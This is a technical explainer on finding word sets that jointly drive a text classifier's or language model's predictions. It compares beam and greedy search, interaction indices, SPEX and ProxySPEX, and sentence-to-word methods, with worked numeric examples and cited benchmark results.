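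### Searching for words to keep

The last column of the table suggests a different search, which starts with every word replaced and puts words back, ranking sets by how well they restore the score. All three words of praise rank highest in its first round. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) uses a beam search of this kind. It starts with no features, adds one per round, and records the best set of each size, so the user can choose between a short explanation and a more reliable one.

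The words this search finds also show which set to remove. If keeping extra words never undoes the label, then removing a set changes the label exactly when the set includes at least one word from every group that is sufficient by itself to produce the label. Here each of the three words of praise is sufficient by itself, so all three must be removed.

The search for words to keep has the opposite weakness. In the earlier "I hate women" example, the score stays at 0.10 unless both "hate" and "women" are present, so at the first step no single word changes the score and the search has no basis for choosing one. A search that removes words finds both immediately, because removing either one drops the score to 0.10.

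Zhou and Shah's own search handles both cases, because it looks for the ranking of words with the highest comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. They define comprehensiveness as the average fall in the score as words disappear in ranked order. Sufficiency is the average shortfall when only the top-ranked words stay, so lower is better. When the two are subtracted, the score of the full text cancels out, and each set S along the ranking contributes

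$$v(S) - v(\text{all words except } S)$$

In the table, this gives −0.009 for "great" and −0.546 for "movie", so the words of praise now rank well ahead. In "I hate women", it gives 0 for "hate" and −0.80 for a word with no influence. Avoiding both plateaus takes only one extra run per set.

Zhou and Shah tested their search on a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, using sentences that averaged 19 words. A beam of width 100 scored 0.720 on the combined measure, compared with 0.697 for width 1 and 0.649 for LIME, the best existing method. Most of the improvement from width 1 to width 100 was reached by width 10. At width 100, the search took 4.4 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME.

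Part of beam search's lead over LIME was inevitable, because the search optimized the measure used to judge it. But it also came first on a measure it hadn't optimized, needing to remove 25.2% of the words on average to change the label, compared with 28.1% for LIME. These results concern rankings of all the words, and the measure it optimized averages over sets of every size, so missing one strong triple would barely affect the score.

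*Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Blei and colleagues, 2021) studies a greedy search for words to keep, using GPT-2, which predicts the next word instead of choosing a class. The search starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the word that most raises the probability of the model's original prediction, until that prediction is again the most probable. In one example, the set already contains "dogs" and the next word should be "bark". Adding "loud" gives "bark" a probability of 0.41, while adding "hungry" gives it 0.13.

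Vafa and colleagues first trained GPT-2 on incomplete texts, which made its predictions from a few words more sensible. They then compared greedy search with exhaustive search on 40 texts. The greedy sets were on average 1.2 times as large as the smallest possible ones. Adding words in the order of their attention or gradient scores gave sets 2.6 to 7.4 times the minimum. A fixed order doesn't account for the words already chosen, so it may add several words that carry the same information. Greedy search remeasures every remaining word at each step.

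### When greedy search has a guarantee

As the previous section mentioned, greedy search achieves at least 63% of the largest possible effect if the effect is submodular and never falls when a word joins the set. Submodularity is a rule of diminishing returns. For any S contained in T and any word w outside T:

$$E(S \cup \{w\}) - E(S) \;\ge\; E(T \cup \{w\}) - E(T)$$

Let E* be the largest joint effect of any k words, and S the words chosen so far. Adding all k of the best words to S would raise the effect to at least E*, since effects never fall. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding each of those words to S separately must sum to at least the gap between E* and E(S). At least one of the k words therefore closes at least 1/k of the gap, and greedy search picks a word at least that good. After k steps,

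$$E(\text{greedy}) \;\ge\; \Big[1-\big(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\big)^k\Big]E^* \;\ge\; \big(1-\tfrac{1}{e}\big)E^* \approx 0.63\,E^*$$

For three words, the search is guaranteed to reach at least 70% of the largest effect. This bound also covers wider beams, because a beam always extends the best set from the previous round. The bound applies only to the size of the effect, so a search could meet it with none of the words in the strongest set.

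Redundant words break the condition when the search removes them. Removing "great", "superb" and "beautiful" in turn adds 0.001, 0.002 and 0.557 to the joint effect, so the gains grow instead of shrinking. The search in the example found a set whose joint effect was under 2% of the largest.

The same words satisfy the condition when the search puts them back, because the score rises by 0.56, then 0.01, then nothing. A short calculation shows why the two directions behave differently. With N for all the words in the text,

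$$E(S \cup \{w\}) - E(S) = v(N \setminus S) - v(N \setminus (S \cup \{w\}))$$

The right-hand side is what w adds to the score when it joins the words still in place. Fewer words are in place as S grows, so if words add more to small texts than to large ones, w's contribution to the joint effect grows with S. Diminishing returns for keeping words therefore mean increasing returns for removing them, and vice versa. A classifier can have diminishing returns in both directions only if its words don't interact.

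Negation breaks the requirement that effects never fall as more words are removed. In "never fails to impress", removing "never" has an effect of 0.80, but removing "fails" as well reduces the joint effect to 0.10.

### Words lost before the search starts

A filter on single words can cause the same kind of failure before beam search begins. If the filter drops a word from the candidate list, beam search cannot find any set containing that word, however wide the beam. If the filter keeps each important word with 90% probability, independently of the others, it keeps all three words of a triple only 73% of the time.

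Filtering words by their leave-one-out scores would work particularly badly when the words are redundant. In the table, the three words of praise score lower than "movie" and "is". Song and colleagues use integrated gradients, which are less prone to this problem because they also include the classifier's gradients near the empty baseline, where each word of praise still affects the output.

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) provides the closest experimental evidence. It compares ways of choosing word substitutions that change a classifier's label. One method ranked the words once, by the effect of replacing each with the unknown-word token, and then made substitutions in that order. Greedy search retested every remaining word after each substitution. Both methods could use the same substitutes.

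On short film reviews, with substitutes from a dictionary of word meanings called HowNet, the fixed order changed BERT's label in 53.6% of cases, compared with 78.6% for greedy search. A random order changed it in 48.8%, so ranking words by their single-word scores helped little. On longer Yelp reviews, the fixed order changed the label in 92.3% of cases and greedy search in 93.2%, but the fixed order needed 344 runs per text instead of 3,668. The fixed order keeps every word, so the experiment doesn't show how much would be lost by a filter that discards some.

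### Evidence that strong sets have strong parts

Beam search would be of little use if complete plateaus were common in real classifiers. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured how often large interactions contain smaller ones that are also important. It used a BERT-type sentiment classifier with 20 film reviews of 256 to 512 words each, and a model that matches images to captions with 20 captioned images.

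Their measure uses Fourier coefficients. The coefficient of a word set measures its interaction averaged over all ways of masking the text, with each word equally likely to stay or go. Let F_k be the collection of sets with the k largest coefficients. The direct subset rate takes each set in F_k, forms every subset that leaves out exactly one word, and counts the share of these subsets that are also in F_k. It then averages the shares:

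$$\text{DSR} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{S \in F_k} \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \mathbf{1}\{S \setminus \{i\} \in F_k\}$$

Suppose the four largest coefficients belong to the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1,3}. The empty set counts as 1 by convention. The sets {1} and {2} also count as 1, because removing their only word leaves the empty set, which is in the collection. The set {1,3} counts as 1/2, because {1} is in the collection and {3} isn't. The rate is the average of these four values, 7/8.

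On both tasks, the rate stayed above 80% for every k Butler and colleagues tried. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because single words score 1 whenever the empty set is in the collection. A collection containing the empty set, seven single words and two pairs whose parts are all unimportant would also reach 80%.

A second measure in the paper, the staircase rate, is closer to what beam search needs. It counts a set only if the set can be built one word at a time, in some order, with every intermediate set also in the collection. This rate was nearly 100%. A stricter rate, which requires every subset to be in the collection, was lower and fell as k grew. Large interactions could therefore nearly always be reached by adding words in at least one order, though some orders passed through sets outside the collection.

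These figures may be higher because of how Butler and colleagues obtained the coefficients. They ran SPEX, an earlier method by Kang and colleagues, on each input until the fitted function explained over 90% of the variation in the model's output. SPEX assumes that a few interactions drive the output. Inputs with many scattered interactions would be the hardest to fit, so selecting only well-fitted inputs would favour simple structure. The unexplained variation, up to 10%, could also include large interactions whose parts are not important.

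The three words of praise illustrate a more basic difficulty. A classifier that returns 1 if any of the three is present and 0 otherwise has a coefficient of 7/8 for the empty set and −1/8 for each of the three words, the three pairs and the triple. Every nonempty subset of these sets is therefore as important as the set itself, and the empty set is more important. The direct subset rate is 100%, but a search that removes words from the full text finds no effect until all three are gone.

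The two results differ because random masking removes about half the text. In a quarter of the maskings, both of the other words of praise are missing, and the remaining one determines the output. Averaging over random maskings can therefore detect redundant words that single-word effects miss. Beam search could use such averages in its first round, but this would require many more runs on heavily altered texts.

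### Comparing searches on equal budgets

Hase and colleagues compared beam-based methods with alternatives that don't grow sets word by word. They gave each method about 1,000 passes through the classifier per explanation, counting both forward and backward passes. They tested the methods on 500 test texts from each of six datasets, using ten BERT classifiers per dataset for most methods. The table gives comprehensiveness on BoolQ for ordinary BERT. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the predicted class's probability when a method removes 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the passage.

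| Method | How it chooses words | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel local search | Improves ten random sets by swapping words | 72.8 |
| Random search | Tests random sets and keeps the best | 55.8 |
| LIME | Takes the highest-scoring single words | 52.0 |
| Ordered search | Tests sets in the order that LIME scores suggest | 51.6 |
| Taylor search | Swaps words using gradients, with a small beam | 46.3 |
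| Anchors | Grows a set of words to keep, with a beam | 29.9 |

Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search. It starts ten runs from random sets of the required size and gives each run 100 passes. At each step, a run swaps words in its current set for words outside it to form a set that no run has tested, and keeps the new set only if it scores better. Swaps can correct an early mistake, which beam search can't do because it never removes a word from a set. Using ten starting points also makes it less likely that every run gets stuck in the same place.

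Anchors, a later method from the group that invented LIME, looks for words that, when kept, nearly always preserve the label while the other words change at random. It combines beam search with a bandit algorithm, which spends more runs on sets whose ranking is still uncertain. Its low score in the table is partly unfair, since it doesn't look for words whose removal damages the prediction. But Hase and colleagues also measured sufficiency, which is closer to its aim, and it scored worse than random search on all six datasets. Anchors has to test the same set against many random changes, so 1,000 passes cover far fewer sets.

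None of this tests a plain beam search that ranks sets by joint effect, which would have been impractical at the experiment's set sizes. BoolQ passages average about 120 words, so removing half means finding a set of 60. Building that set greedily, one word at a time, would take about 5,400 passes, and 1,000 passes are enough to choose only eight words. Random search can test a 60-word set with a single pass. Beam search would compare much better with random search on sets of two or three words.

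Yoo and colleagues tested plain beam search at different widths, but they substituted synonym-like words and measured label changes instead of joint effects. The table shows how often each search changed BERT's label, with the average number of runs in brackets.

| Reviews and source of substitutes | Greedy | Beam, K = 8 | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, HowNet | 78.6% (214) | 81.2% (632) | 82.4% (2,039) |
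| Film reviews, WordNet | 59.4% (69) | 65.8% (303) | 65.4% (2,078) |
| Yelp, HowNet | 93.2% (3,668) | 95.6% (19,810) | 96.6% (62,346) |
| Yelp, WordNet | 63.2% (1,480) | 67.3% (9,674) | 74.9% (28,971) |

Widening the beam from 1 to 8 gained 2 to 7 points but took three to seven times as many runs. The particle swarm keeps 60 altered versions of a text and repeatedly mixes them with the best versions so far. In the last row, the swarm succeeded on 7.6% more of the texts than the beam, so the beam had missed substitutions that do change the label. On the film reviews, the swarm gained almost nothing.

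Genetic algorithms also combine and alter many candidates at once, but Yoo and colleagues found one less successful than greedy search on Yelp with all three sources of substitutes, even though it used more runs. In *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, Burger and Walter (2025) chose a genetic algorithm for the related problem of finding the fewest word changes that substantially alter a LIME explanation. They argue that existing greedy searches are suited to proving that such changes exist but not to finding the smallest number.

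### Comparing searches with the exact answer

Only exhaustive search can show how often a heuristic misses the best set. Hase and colleagues ran one on the 500 shortest SST-2 test texts, which typically have ten tokens or fewer. The best possible comprehensiveness for ordinary BERT was 56.29. Parallel local search reached 56.28, random search 56.11 and LIME 52.42. Random search did so well because a ten-token text has at most 252 sets of any one size, so these results are weak evidence about long texts.

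*A Sea of Words* (2022) compared the usual version of Anchors with one that examines every possible anchor in a text, and found that their outputs were very similar. This suggests that beam search can work well for finding words to keep, a search that redundant words make easier. The comparison did not cover searches for words to remove.

The other exact comparisons come from outside text classification. In *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates*, Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026) removed groups of related columns from tables of data, such as credit and income records, until the prediction changed. In 2,048 cases small enough for exhaustive search, the greedy path needed the smallest possible number of groups 86.9% of the time and more than that 9.2% of the time. These figures should add up to 100%, because no path can need fewer than the minimum, so at least one must be slightly wrong. On larger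 tables, beam search found a smaller set than the greedy path in 6.1% of cases.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, report the least favourable result for beam search. They studied neurons in image classifiers, which researchers often describe with formulas such as "cat or car, and white". Beam search builds the formula one concept at a time, looking for the best match between the places where the concepts appear and the places where the neuron is active. When the concepts overlapped, 10% to 40% of the formulas it found weren't the best available. Overlapping concepts resemble redundant words because the value of each depends on which others are already chosen, but the percentages don't apply to text.

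Si and Zhang (2026) give an example of a pure plateau in *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*. They studied systems that infer a small program from a few examples of its input and output, and searched for edits to the examples that would make the system infer the wrong program. In 60 tasks that required two edits, the first edit could look harmless until the second was made. Greedy search solved none of the tasks, while exhaustive search and a beam of width 32 solved all of them. But there were only 18 or 21 possible first edits, so the beam kept them all and tested every pair. The result shows how badly greedy search can do on a plateau, but it doesn't show that a beam would succeed if it had to discard some first edits.

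### Checking a search

The cheapest check takes one extra run, with every candidate word replaced at once. If the score falls sharply although no single word had a noticeable effect, the influence must come from a combination, and the first round has probably ranked words by noise. (An almost empty text can produce an odd score, so it makes sense to try this with two replacement methods.)

Exhaustive search is often practical. With 40 candidates, testing every set of up to three words takes about 11 seconds at 1,000 classifier runs per second. Someone with thousands of texts can search a random sample exhaustively and count how often beam search misses the best set. If it misses none in 60 texts, its true miss rate is probably below 5%. Misses are more likely in long texts, so the sample should include some.

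The next option is to widen the beam. With 40 candidates, setting K to 40 keeps every word after the first round, so the search tests every pair and can't miss the strongest one. This takes at most 2,340 runs for sets of up to three words. If widening the beam changes the result, the narrower beam was too narrow. Even if the result stays the same, the search could still have missed a triple whose pairs have no effect. In rare cases a wider beam does worse, because it extends more sets, and the resulting pairs can displace the one that leads to the best triple.

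Random restarts can find such triples, but only if they start from large sets. A random triple from 40 candidates is the right one once in 9,880 attempts on average. If the experimenter instead replaces each candidate with a probability of one half, one attempt in eight, on average, replaces all three words of praise. The chance that at least one of 35 attempts does so is 99%.

The experimenter then takes an altered text with a low score and restores its replaced words one at a time, keeping each original word if the score stays low and replacing it again if the score recovers. For the example sentence, this ends with only "great", "superb" and "beautiful" replaced. With 40 candidates, it takes about 20 runs after the random attempts, or about 55 in total. Different starting sets can lead to different final sets, so it's best to repeat the procedure several times and compare the joint effects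 of the final sets.

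## Finding joint influences without growing sets word by word

Beam search measures small word sets before larger ones, so it can miss a set that has a strong effect if its smaller subsets have none. The main alternative is to run the classifier on thousands of versions of a text, each with many words replaced, and calculate which word sets best explain the differences in the scores. This can reveal redundant words because some versions happen to lack all of them.

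### Interaction indices

A Möbius coefficient measures how words interact when replacements stand in for all the others. An interaction index measures the same interaction with various other words in place and takes a weighted average. If T is a set of other words that stay, the interaction of the words in S is

$$\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(T \cup L)$$

When T is empty, this is the Möbius coefficient m(S). The user chooses a largest set size d. Three well-known indices treat interactions among more than d words differently:

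- Shapley-Taylor returns the ordinary Möbius coefficients for sets of fewer than d words. It divides every interaction of d or more words equally among the d-word sets inside it.
- Faith-Shap gives a number to every set of up to d words, so that adding up the numbers of the sets present in an altered text predicts its score as closely as possible. It gives most weight to texts that keep nearly all the words or hardly any.
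- Faith-Banzhaf does the same but gives every altered text equal weight.

For the earlier classifier that returns 1 if any of three words of praise is present and 0 otherwise, the indices with d = 2 are:

| Index | Each word | Each pair | Predicted score with 0, 1, 2 and 3 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 1.00 | −0.67 | 0, 1.00, 1.33, 1.00 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.83 | −0.50 | 0, 0.83, 1.17, 1.00 |
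| Faith-Banzhaf | 0.75 | −0.50 | 0.13, 0.88, 1.13, 0.88 |

The Faith-Banzhaf predictions include a constant of 0.125. Faith-Shap, Faith-Banzhaf and Shapley-Taylor all give the pairs negative values, which correctly shows that the words are redundant. But all three also predict a lower score for one word than for two, when the true score is 1 in both cases. Only an index with d = 3 would get every score right.

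SHAP-IQ estimates such indices from a random sample of altered texts. Each run contributes to the estimate for every set, with a weight and a sign that depend on which of the set's words are present. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) explain that this method is fast but imprecise, and that its errors grow with the size of the sets. KernelSHAP-IQ instead fits the numbers for all the sets together by regression. It is more accurate, but fitting so many numbers takes a very large number of runs.

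Both approaches produce a number for every set of up to d words. A 20-word text has 6,195 sets of up to four words, and a 100-word text has about 4.1 million. This growth explains the limit of about 20 inputs mentioned earlier, though the limit depends on d. Kang and colleagues could compute sets of four for reviews of up to 15 words, sets of three for up to 31 words, and pairs for up to 63.

### How SPEX finds sets without listing them

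SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, avoids listing the sets by assuming that only a few matter. It describes the classifier's behaviour with Fourier coefficients, one for each word set T:

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S) \qquad\qquad v(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

The first formula compares texts that keep an even number of the words in T with texts that keep an odd number. The second turns the coefficients back into scores. For "never fails", the invented scores were 0.90 with both words, 0.30 with only "never", 0.10 with only "fails" and 0.80 with neither:

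| Word set T | Calculation | F(T) |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0.80 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.90) / 4 | 0.525 |
| "never" | (0.80 − 0.30 + 0.10 − 0.90) / 4 | −0.075 |
| "fails" | (0.80 + 0.30 − 0.10 − 0.90) / 4 | 0.025 |
| "never", "fails" | (0.80 − 0.30 − 0.10 + 0.90) / 4 | 0.325 |

The two single-word coefficients are small. Without them, the second formula gives 0.85 when both words or neither are present and 0.20 when only one is, which is close to the real scores. The fit, called faithfulness or R², is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variation in the scores. It is 0.94 here. A surrogate that kept the single-word coefficients and dropped the pair would have an R² of 0.06.

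A function is sparse if a few coefficients are large and nearly all the others are close to zero. SPEX looks for the large ones in three steps.

#### Sorting the sets into buckets

SPEX first assigns each word a random subset of b on/off switches, recorded as a string of b bits. It then runs the classifier once for every setting of the switches, keeping a word if an odd number of its switches are on. With b = 8, this takes 256 runs.

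A Fourier transform of the 256 scores gives 256 numbers, called buckets. Each is the sum of the coefficients of many word sets. SPEX finds a set's bucket by adding the strings of its words bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. If "never" has the string 01100000 and "fails" has 11000000, the pair's coefficient goes into bucket 10100000. Because few coefficients are large, many buckets include only one large coefficient.

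#### Identifying the set in a bucket

The sum in a bucket doesn't show which set it came from. To find out, SPEX repeats the 256 runs but reverses the status of a chosen group of words, replacing the ones it had kept and restoring the ones it had replaced. This reverses the sign of a coefficient if the group contains an odd number of the set's words, so each repetition shows whether that number is odd or even for the set in every bucket.

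A few questions are enough to find a set of one word. If eight words are numbered 0 to 7 in binary, three groups are enough, each containing the words with a 1 in one binary place. Word 5 is 101, so the sign changes for the first and third groups but not for the second. These three groups are not enough for larger sets, because words 1 (001) and 4 (100) together produce the same pattern as word 5.

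SPEX takes its groups from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. Receivers normally use such codes to find a few wrong bits in a message, and SPEX uses one to find the few words that belong to a set. The code's strength, t, is 5 in the experiments, so every set of up to five words produces a different pattern of signs. If a set has fewer than five words, the code can still identify it when noise from other coefficients has reversed some of the signs, up to two for a set of three words.

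The number of groups grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. A text of 36 words needs 27 groups, and one of 1,992 words needs 55.

#### Separating sets that share a bucket

SPEX does this for three independent assignments of random strings. Two sets have a 1 in 256 chance of sharing a bucket under one assignment, but only about a 1 in 17 million chance under all three. When SPEX identifies a set in one bucket, it estimates the set's coefficient and subtracts it from the set's buckets under the other assignments. This can leave another large coefficient alone in its bucket, so SPEX tries to decode the remaining buckets again, repeating the process until it finds no new sets.

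The result is a surrogate that adds up only the coefficients SPEX found. It can predict the score of any altered text, and the joint effect of any word set follows without another run of the classifier:

$$E(S) = 2\sum_{T:\ |T \cap S|\ \text{odd}} (-1)^{|T|}\, F(T)$$

For "never" and "fails", this gives 2 × (0.075 − 0.025) = 0.10, the joint effect found earlier. Möbius coefficients and the interaction indices can also be calculated from F. Kang and colleagues chose not to search for Möbius coefficients directly because those coefficients amplify noise, whereas a Fourier coefficient averages scores. The Möbius coefficient of a five-word set adds and subtracts 32 scores, so independent errors in those scores make it about 5.7 times as noisy as one score.

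### What SPEX achieves and what it assumes

SPEX runs the classifier 3 × 256 × (number of groups + 1) times, where 3 is the number of assignments and 256 is the number of switch settings. That is 21,504 runs for texts of 12 to 36 words and 43,008 for texts of about 1,000 to 2,000 words. At 1,000 runs per second, the longest texts take 43 seconds. For texts of fewer than 15 words, running the classifier on every possible version takes fewer runs than SPEX.

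Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. In the first, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, classified 160 film reviews. In the other two, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered questions about a text. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require operations such as counting or adding. For these two tasks, the score v measures how likely the model is to produce its original answer after the text has changed. The units were sentences for HotpotQA and words for DROP and the film reviews.

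The table gives the average R² on 10,000 random maskings per text. The middle column shows the higher of the scores for LIME and Banzhaf values. Banzhaf values resemble Shapley values but weight all altered texts equally.

| Task and length | SPEX | Best single-unit scores | Best interaction index that could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
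| Reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | – |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | – |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | – |

SPEX was about as accurate as the best index on short texts. On the longest reviews and HotpotQA texts, its R² was roughly 20% higher than the best single-unit scores achieved, a gain of 0.10 to 0.12. The gain on the longest DROP texts was smaller. SHAP had a negative R² for most text lengths, so it predicted worse than a constant would. Shapley values aren't designed for this test, because they only have to add up to the right total for the full text.

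People marked which sentences were needed to answer each HotpotQA question. The share of sentences that were marked was larger in SPEX's ten strongest sets than in those of Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf with d = 3, and SPEX needed fewer runs. In one text of 128 sentences, its strongest three-sentence interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. But a set consisting of a single marked sentence also has a share of 100%, so a high share doesn't prove that SPEX found the right combinations.

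In another experiment, Kang and colleagues used SPEX to examine a mistake by GPT-4o mini. The prompt changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people, so there was no reason to pull the lever. The model still gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that the two uses of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model toward the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that these words made the model respond as if it were answering the original problem. This is plausible, but testing it would require further edits to the prompt.

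SPEX can fail when the function isn't sparse, but the evidence for sparsity is fairly good. The surrogates for the longest reviews needed an average of only 82 coefficients, far fewer than the number of words. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also reports that interactions in large language models are highly sparse. However, the 82 coefficients are only the ones SPEX could find, and they leave 29% of the variation in those reviews' scores unexplained. The unexplained part could contain many small interactions or a few large ones that SPEX failed to decode.

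Three tasks are also a narrow test. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, argue that researchers should test an interpretation method on at least dozens of tasks. They list SPEX, which Yu helped develop, among the language-model methods that struggle to meet some of the paper's standards.

### ProxySPEX and its boosted trees

Tens of thousands of runs are practical for DistilBERT but not for a large language model. ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, reduces the number of runs by further assuming that large interactions usually contain smaller ones that also matter.

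The method starts by replacing random words and running the classifier on the altered texts. It then trains gradient-boosted decision trees to predict the classifier's scores from which words are present. A decision tree checks a series of conditions, such as whether "never" is present, and gives a predicted score at the end of each path. Boosting adds many trees one at a time, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier trees.

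A program can calculate the Fourier coefficients of a tree from the bottom up. At each question, it adds the two branches' coefficients for each set of words and halves the sum to get the coefficient of that set. Half the difference between them is the coefficient of the set with the question's word added.

Suppose a tree splits first on "never" and then on "fails". If "never" is absent, the scores are 0.80 and 0.10, so the coefficients in that branch are 0.45 for the empty set and 0.35 for "fails". If "never" is present, the scores are 0.30 and 0.90, and the coefficients are 0.60 and −0.30. Half the difference between the two "fails" coefficients, 0.35 and −0.30, is 0.325, which matches the pair's coefficient in the earlier table.

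The program adds up the coefficients from all the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the complete list on reviews and captioned images. An optional last step adjusts the coefficients to fit the original scores more closely.

#### Choosing the best set to remove

The coefficients don't immediately show which r words to remove, so Butler and colleagues pose the choice as an integer program. In this standard type of problem, a solver chooses whole numbers that maximize or minimize a sum under given constraints.

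They first convert the surrogate to Möbius coefficients. For "never fails", the predicted score is

$$0.80 - 0.50a - 0.70b + 1.30c$$

where a is 1 if "never" stays, b is 1 if "fails" stays, and c is 1 if both stay. The constraints c ≤ a, c ≤ b and a + b ≤ 1 + c force c to have the right value. If exactly one word has to go, then a + b = 1 and c = 0. The lowest possible score is 0.10, which the solver reaches by removing "never".

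With a few hundred coefficients, solving the program takes negligible time compared with running the language model. The solution is the best set under the surrogate but might not be the best for the classifier, so it makes sense to run the classifier once more with those words removed and measure the real joint effect.

#### Results

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on 20 film reviews, 50 texts each from HotpotQA and DROP, and 50 captioned images, where the units were image patches and caption words. On the reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX reached the same faithfulness as SPEX with about a tenth as many runs. The speedup was smaller, about three times for reviews and five times for captioned images, partly because training the trees takes time.

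The main comparison was with LASSO, a linear surrogate that sets the scores of most words to zero. Each method got between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n runs, which is about 6,900 to 27,700 for a text of 400 words. ProxySPEX was 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO on average, and it kept improving with more runs after LASSO had stopped. Removing the words and sentences that ProxySPEX identified also changed the model's output over 20% more than removing those that LASSO identified. At the largest number of runs in that removal test, SPEX beat LASSO only on the reviews.

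Another experiment compared the integer program with random search, which did well in the comparison by Hase and colleagues. The researchers removed some of the 96 attention heads (the units that compute attention weights) in three layers of a Llama model that was answering history questions. They scored 5,000 random selections of heads and trained ProxySPEX and LASSO on the results. On new questions, the heads chosen by ProxySPEX left the model more accurate than LASSO's choice or the best of 5,000 random selections with the same number of heads.

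ProxySPEX has a weakness similar to beam search's, because a tree also chooses one word at a time. If a pair matters but neither word has an effect when averaged over the random maskings, starting with either word doesn't improve the tree's fit. In a simulation with ten random five-word interactions and no smaller ones, the boosted trees did poorly. SPEX doesn't need smaller interactions, because its code identifies all five words together. Redundant words are less of a problem for ProxySPEX than for beam search, because random maskings reveal their effects.

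The coefficients also describe the trees rather than the classifier. Thies and colleagues' ProxySHAP tries to correct for this by calculating the interactions in the trees exactly, estimating the interactions in whatever the trees failed to predict, and adding the two. On 54 datasets, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, and it works with thousands of features.

But the correction sometimes makes the estimates worse. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. With more features, the number of runs should be much larger than n^(k−1), where n is the number of features and k is the size of the largest interaction. For triples in a 200-word text, this means many more than 40,000 runs, so it's better to use the trees alone.

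### Pairs of tokens inside the network

SPEX and ProxySPEX need only the classifier's scores. In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) use the network's internals instead. They take any method that scores single tokens and measure how the presence of one token changes the score the method gives another.

To measure how token j influences token i, the method keeps i in the text, masks various other tokens, and records i's attribution each time with and without j. The influence of j on i is a Shapley-weighted average of the differences. The influences of all the other tokens on i, plus the attribution i gets when it is the only token present, add up to i's ordinary attribution.

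In "never fails", the Shapley value of "never" is only 0.15 because two larger effects partly cancel. The value of "never" is −0.50 without "fails", and the presence of "fails" adds 0.65. The same calculation for "fails" splits its Shapley value of −0.05 into −0.70 and 0.65. The two influences of 0.65 add up to the pair's interaction of 1.30. In general, if the underlying scores are Shapley values, the two influences between a pair of tokens are equal and add up to the pair's Shapley-Taylor index with d = 2.

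With other attribution methods, two words can influence each other's scores by different amounts. Baniecki and colleagues applied their method to Google's Gemma 3 language model using AttnLRP, which traces a model's output back through its layers to the input tokens. In a prompt about a vegan recipe, the strongest interactions included "is" with "vegan" and "honey" with "butter". In a medical prompt, "pulmonary" got a higher score when "embolism" was present.

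Adding the interactions helped to find the word pairs that people had labelled in a sample of prompts, which had two to four such pairs. Baniecki and colleagues describe this as a qualitative demonstration on a few prompts, so it doesn't show that the method is more accurate than competing methods.

The method computes the averages exactly for prompts of fewer than 20 tokens and uses sampling for longer ones. The exact calculation needs an attribution for every masked version of the prompt, and a 19-token prompt has about 524,000 of them. The method covers only pairs, so it would split the joint influence of three redundant words among three pairs.

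### From sentences to words

Another way to handle a long text is to examine the words only in its most important sentences. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called MExGen, which scores each sentence, splits the few with the highest scores into phrases or words, and then scores all the units again.

Their variant of LIME uses 5 or 10 runs per unit and removes only a few units at a time, which keeps the altered texts close to the original. Suppose a document has 40 sentences of 20 words each. At 10 runs per unit, scoring the sentences takes 400 runs. Splitting three of them into words leaves 97 units (37 sentences and 60 words), which take another 970 runs. The total is 1,370 runs, compared with 8,000 for scoring all 800 words.

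MExGen also works when a company's interface returns only text. It scores each new output by its similarity to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested it on summaries and question answering by removing up to 20% of the tokens, starting with the highest-ranked, and measuring how far the output score fell. It beat PartitionSHAP, a method that gives one score to each stretch of text, for seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The largest gap was for Llama 3 on questions about short passages, where the area under the resulting curve was 56.4 for MExGen and 38.5 for PartitionSHAP.

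Removing a whole sentence measures the joint effect of all its words, but MExGen doesn't measure the joint effect of words in different sentences. If two sentences contain the same information, removing either one alone may change nothing, so a leave-one-out version of MExGen would split neither. The important words in them would then never get their own scores, just as a filter can drop important words before a beam search starts. When the sentence scores are reliable, MExGen could serve as the filter, and beam search could then combine words from the sentences MExGen splits.

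### Turning the choice of a set into a continuous problem

A search over word sets makes a yes-or-no choice about each word. Replacing those choices with numbers that can change gradually makes it possible to search by gradient descent. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* to find sets of attention heads and neurons inside a language model, such as those that contribute most to gender bias.

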